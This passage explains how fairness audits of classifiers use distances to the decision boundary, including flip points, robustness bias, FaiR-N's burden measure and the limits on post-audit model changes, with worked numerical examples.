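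Race also made little difference to his closest flip point when every other feature could change. His age at that point was 30.3 with his race recorded as Black and 29.9 with it recorded as Asian. But when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary held his education at 11th grade, the ages were 41.9 and 32.4. The two flip points had the same occupation and marital status, and their weekly hours were 44.3 and 42.4.

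The effect of race may have been larger than it looked from the probability, which fell only from 0.9989 to 0.9982. That fall corresponds to a drop in the logit difference from 6.8 to 6.3, which is 7% of the way to zero.

This evidence is still about one man, and the search that produced it can miss the closest point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also held his education fixed only after the unrestricted comparison had shown little, and an auditor who tries enough restrictions will probably find a gap somewhere. They reasonably conclude that race can influence the model's decisions about people with little education. To show how often it does, they would have to repeat the comparison for many people.

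### Many applicants at once

For a group, the auditor puts the records in a matrix D, with one row per person and one column per feature. The closest flip points go in a matrix B in the same order. Each row of F = B − D is the change that moves one person's record to the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary analyse F separately for correctly and incorrectly classified people, using pivoted QR and principal component analysis.

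Suppose three refused applicants need these changes:

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Pivoted QR first picks the longest column, income, which has length √(4² + 3²) = 5. It then removes from the other columns any part that is a multiple of the income column. This shortens the savings column from about 4.5 to 0.8 and leaves the age column at 1, so age ranks second and savings last. A feature can therefore rank low because it duplicates a higher-ranked one, even if the model uses it. The ranking also depends on units. Measuring age in months instead of years would multiply its column by 12 and put age first.

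Principal component analysis finds combinations of features instead. Here the first component is about 0.75 times income plus 0.67 times savings, and it accounts for 97% of the total squared length of the changes. The usual version of the method subtracts the average row first, which can remove the pattern the auditor is looking for. If every refused applicant needed the same rise in income, subtracting the average would leave only zeros. The auditor should skip that step or report the average change too.

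On the FICO data, the average number of months in file was the most influential feature for changes in both directions. The external risk estimate, which summarizes other risk markers, had no influence, but only in the sense that the shortest changes didn't use it. For the first applicant, changing that estimate together with the percentage of accounts never delinquent did reverse the rating.

The same caution applies to gender in the credit-card model. Only about 0.5% of customers had a closest flip point of a different gender, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that gender is not influential. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns against this inference. A nearest change that includes race or gender shows that the decision depends on that attribute, but the decision may still depend on it when the nearest change leaves it out. The one-query audits described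 earlier have the same limitation.

Results for a group can also differ from those for one person. Gender had no effect on the prediction for the machine operator, but about 40% of low-income women born in Mexico had a closest flip point that was male. Nearly all the women born there had low incomes. Among men born there, fewer than 1% had a closest flip point that was female.

### Retraining on flip points

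Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also deliberately created a bias and then used flip points to try to repair it. They removed 70% of the customers under 35 from the credit-card training data and trained a new network. Age went from the least influential feature to the third most influential, and being younger now counted against a customer.

To repair this, they selected customers labelled "default" whose closest flip point had a higher age, and customers labelled "no default" whose closest flip point had a lower age. They added these flip points to the training data, each with its customer's label, and retrained the network. For instance, if a 25-year-old labelled "default" had a flip point at age 40, the network learned to label that point "default" too. This pushes the boundary away from the customer, toward higher ages.

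Age fell to 11th place, and test accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that the model otherwise behaved as before, but acknowledge that adding artificial data can have unintended effects.

This shows that retraining can change the directions to the boundary without reducing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the model became fairer, because the repair acted directly on flip points and was tested mainly by analyzing flip points again. Comparing refusal and error rates for younger and older customers before and after retraining would have been a more independent test. The added labels are also guesses, because nobody observed whether the artificial 40-year-old would default. Restoring the missing young customers would have been the obvious remedy here, but an owner whose data never included them doesn't have that option.

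### Groups at different distances

An auditor can also compare groups by distance alone. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) use the term "robustness bias" for cases in which members of one group are significantly closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else. They illustrate it with two classifiers that accuracy can't distinguish, because both label every point correctly. With one classifier, changes up to a certain length can alter the label of 70% of one subgroup but only 30% of another. With the other, changes up to that length can alter the label of 30% of each subgroup.

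Their measure starts with a curve showing, for each distance τ, the share of a group that the model classifies correctly and that is more than τ from the boundary. Let A be the area under this curve for the group, and A′ the corresponding area for everyone else. The measure is

σ = (A − A′)/A′,

so a group with σ = −0.25 has an area 25% smaller than everyone else's.

The area under such a curve equals the group's average distance, with misclassified people counted as zero, so σ combines distance and accuracy. Suppose correctly classified people are 0.5 from the boundary on average in both groups, but the model correctly classifies 60% of one group and 80% of the other. The areas are 0.3 and 0.4, so σ = −0.25 for the less accurately classified group, even though its correct decisions are just as robust on average. Nanda and colleagues also define a gap at a single τ that includes only correctly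 classified people, which avoids this problem.

Nanda and colleagues tested networks on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The networks predicted which of five age groups each person belonged to. The researchers regard predicting age from faces as a flawed task and use it only as an illustration. Across all the networks, faces labelled Black and those aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust, while faces labelled Asian and those under 15 tended to be more robust. The results for people aged 15 to 25 or over 60 depended on the network. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the model.

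The race and age results may be connected. If more of the Asian faces are children's, for example, a gap between races could appear even if the networks treated faces of the same age alike. Comparing races within each age group would test this. The networks also classified only 66% to 71% of test faces correctly, so differences in accuracy could have affected σ considerably.

### When the estimate creates the gap

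Nanda and colleagues checked their estimates against exact distances for a linear classifier, using 151 groups from five datasets. DeepFool got the sign of σ right for 125 groups, as did Carlini and Wagner's penalty search. Randomised smoothing got it right for only 101, compared with about 75 expected from guessing.

DeepFool's 26 errors are surprising if it ran on the same linear classifier, because a first-order step from the logits should give the exact distance. Some gaps may have been so small that a slight error changed their sign, or the software may have linearised probabilities rather than logits. On the image networks, DeepFool and the penalty search agreed on the sign of the gap in 708 of 755 comparisons, though both could have missed the same boundary points.

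Search errors distort a comparison between groups mainly when they are larger for one group than for another. Suppose a search overestimates distances by 20% for one group and by 50% for a second, perhaps because the boundary curves more near the second. If the true average distance is 1 for both groups, the auditor measures 1.2 and 1.5 and reports a gap that doesn't exist. If the true averages are 1.25 and 1, both measurements are 1.5 and the auditor misses a real gap. A larger sample won't correct either mistake. The auditor needs a better search or certified lower bounds on the distances.

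### The burden of a refusal

For someone who wants a refusal reversed, a long distance to the boundary is a disadvantage. *FaiR-N* therefore defines a group's burden as its average distance, counting approved people as zero. Its training loss is

prediction loss + λ_F × (difference in burden) + λ_R / (average distance of everyone),

where λ_F and λ_R set the weights of the two penalties. The first penalty brings the groups' burdens together, and the second pushes the boundary away from everyone.

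To save computation, the method uses the logit difference as the distance. On the Adult data, the difference in burden between men and women fell from about 0.69 to 0.03 on this scale. The gap in true positive rates (the shares of high earners the model identified) fell from 40 percentage points to 5, and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.8%.

Rescaling the logits would change these figures without moving the boundary, so *FaiR-N* separately checks them with a genetic algorithm that searches for changes to the inputs themselves. By this measure the difference in burden fell from 0.68 to 0.06, so the improvement wasn't just a change in the scale of the scores. These distances are still upper bounds, and the search could have worked better for one group than for the other.

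Two groups can also have equal burdens even though their refused members face different average distances. If a model refuses 40% of one group at an average distance of 1 and 20% of another at an average distance of 2, both burdens are 0.4, but refused members of the second group are, on average, twice as far from the boundary. An auditor should report the refusal rate and the average distance among refused people separately.

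The same distance can also be favorable under one measure and unfavorable under another: a correctly refused applicant far from the boundary is robust by Nanda and colleagues' measure but heavily burdened by the *FaiR-N* measure. An audit should therefore also keep distances for approved and refused people separate, because being close to the boundary makes an approval easier to lose and a refusal easier to reverse.

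Robustness and fairness between groups can conflict within one model. On the Adult data, *FaiR-N* found that a stronger penalty on lack of robustness could increase the difference in burden between groups. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) proves for a simplified setting that, of the three optimal classifiers it compares, the one that balances errors between groups has the smallest average distance from examples to its boundary.

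### Unequal distances and unequal treatment

Two groups can differ in their average distance to the boundary even if a model applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender approves all applicants with incomes above 50, and refused applicants have an average income of 30 in one group and 40 in another. Their average distances are 20 and 10, although two people with the same income always get the same decision. The gap may reflect an injustice in how people came to have those incomes, and the lender may have reasons to reduce it, but the gap doesn't show that the model treats similar people differently.

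A lender can also treat two groups unequally when their average distances to the boundary are equal. Suppose the lender requires an income of 50 from one group and 60 from the other, and refused applicants average 40 and 50, respectively. Refused applicants in both groups are then 10 below their boundary on average, but an applicant with an income of 55 is approved in one group and refused in the other. Comparing each person with a copy that differs only in group membership would reveal this unequal treatment.

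*FaiR-N* similarly notes that a perfectly accurate classifier has no difference in error rates between men and women, but refused women may still be farther from the boundary than refused men. In practice, the paper's penalty on burden also reduced differences in error rates, though it isn't guaranteed to.

### Objections to the nearest change

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's complaint that a closest counterfactual is ill-defined doesn't apply to the formula in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which sets a target score instead of asking for a different label. For an input x and a target y′, it looks for the x′ that minimises

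λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d is a distance, and increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. If the target is the score at the boundary, this is another way of searching for the closest flip point. In an example about diabetes risk, the target was 0.5 and the counterfactuals reached 0.51.

Choosing d is a more serious difficulty. The paper trains a network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and the LSAT entrance exam. One Black student had a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28. These are the nearest changes that would give her or him an average predicted grade, with race coded as 1 for Black and 0 for white:

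| Distance | Race can take any value | Race must be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, original units | GPA 3.5, LSAT 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white |
| Euclidean, scaled by spread | GPA 3.5, LSAT 39.8, race 0.4 | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white |
| ℓ₁, scaled by spread | GPA 3.3, LSAT 34.4, race 0.1 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |

The advice on grades and exam scores depends on the scale, as in the earlier example of the two lenders. But race changes in every row, so the evidence that the prediction depends on race holds whichever scale is used. An auditor can repeat the analysis under several reasonable scales and keep only the findings that hold under all of them.

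Several of these nearest points also describe people who could not exist. Their values include a race of −0.3, which is not a valid category, and a GPA of 5.3, which is off the usual scale. The paper recommends limiting each feature to its range in the data and each categorical feature to its actual categories. It emphasizes that a counterfactual should be a "possible world" as well as a close one.

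Limits on single features don't rule out impossible combinations. Suppose two features are nearly identical in all real records and the score is x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). For a person with both features equal to 5, the score is 5, and lowering x₁ while raising x₂ can reach the boundary at a distance of 0.34. If the two features have to stay equal, the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), which is 7.1 away.

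Something like this may have happened with the FICO data. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary started with 23 features and removed three that nearly duplicated others. In the network trained on all 23, those three were the most influential in reversing decisions. Removing them also raised test accuracy from 70.8% to 72.9%. An impossible point is useless as advice, but it can still be useful to an auditor because it shows a weakness that a data-entry error or a dishonest applicant might trigger.

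Another objection is that several changes may be almost equally short, as often happens in image models. The FICO applicant had 29 pairs of features to choose from, and presenting one pair as the explanation would hide the rest. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests starting the search from several random points and offering a varied set of results, which also helps when the nearest change is one the person can't make. But an owner who picks which changes to disclose could leave out the embarrassing ones, so an auditor should choose the selection rule in advance.

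A boundary direction shows which changes to a person's features would change the model's output, not what would happen if the person made those changes. At the closest flip point for the machine operator in the Adult data, he is married to someone in the armed forces and works in technical support. The network associates these features with higher incomes, but marriage wouldn't necessarily raise his pay. Changing jobs might also alter his hours, which the search treats as a separate variable.

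*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* deliberately uses no causal model. One purpose of its counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their records, which doesn't require a causal model because correcting a mistyped income doesn't change anyone's age or occupation. An audit of how a classifier responds to its inputs doesn't need one either, but advice about what to do next requires knowing how one change in a person's life affects the others. According to the paper, large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

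### Changing the model after the audit

All these measurements describe the model the auditor examined. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could change a model after passing an audit without contradicting its audit answers.

They measure unfairness by the difference between two groups' approval rates. The auditor checks the decisions for at most B people in a fixed dataset. The company can then deploy any classifier that gives those people the same decisions. To widen the difference, it would approve refused members of the favoured group and refuse approved members of the other. Let N be the number of people whose decisions it could usefully change in this way, and s the size of the larger group. Whichever people the auditor checks, the company can increase the difference by at least

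(N − B)/s,

or zero if B exceeds N. The reason is that each check protects only one decision, and changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by at least 1/s.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the model approves 600 in the first and 500 in the second. The company could increase the difference by changing the 400 refusals in the first group and the 500 approvals in the second, so N = 900. After 100 checks, it can still increase the difference by 80 percentage points, from 10 to 90. For groups of equal size, the formula gives exactly the increase that remains possible when the auditor makes the best choice of people to check.

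Requiring the audit to be representative leaves the auditor slightly worse off. Suppose the 100 people must include 50 from each group, and the difference between the groups' approval rates in the audit must be within 5 percentage points of the true difference. The auditor can then use only about 57 checks to protect decisions that the company would want to change, and the possible increase is about 0.84.

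These figures assume that a company can relabel anyone at will. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, Verma and colleagues found much smaller increases. With logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, little manipulation was possible once the auditor had checked about 50 people.

An auditor can use distance to the boundary to choose whom to check. For linear models, Verma and colleagues prioritized people near the boundary, which generally left less room for manipulation than choosing people at random. A small shift in a linear boundary changes the decisions closest to it first, so keeping those decisions unchanged limits how far the boundary can move. For neural networks, they ranked people by the model's confidence, which is a less reliable guide to distance. If a company can relabel anyone, a person's distance from the boundary makes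 no difference.

A company can change distances after an audit even more easily than decisions. Suppose an auditor finds that an applicant with an income of 60 is 10 above the boundary. The company could later move the boundary to 59.9, which would leave the applicant approved but cut the distance to 0.1. To confirm that the measured distances still hold, an auditor therefore has to recheck boundary points on the deployed model, as well as the original decisions. Verma and colleagues study only a single audit and leave repeated audits and monitoring during use to future work.
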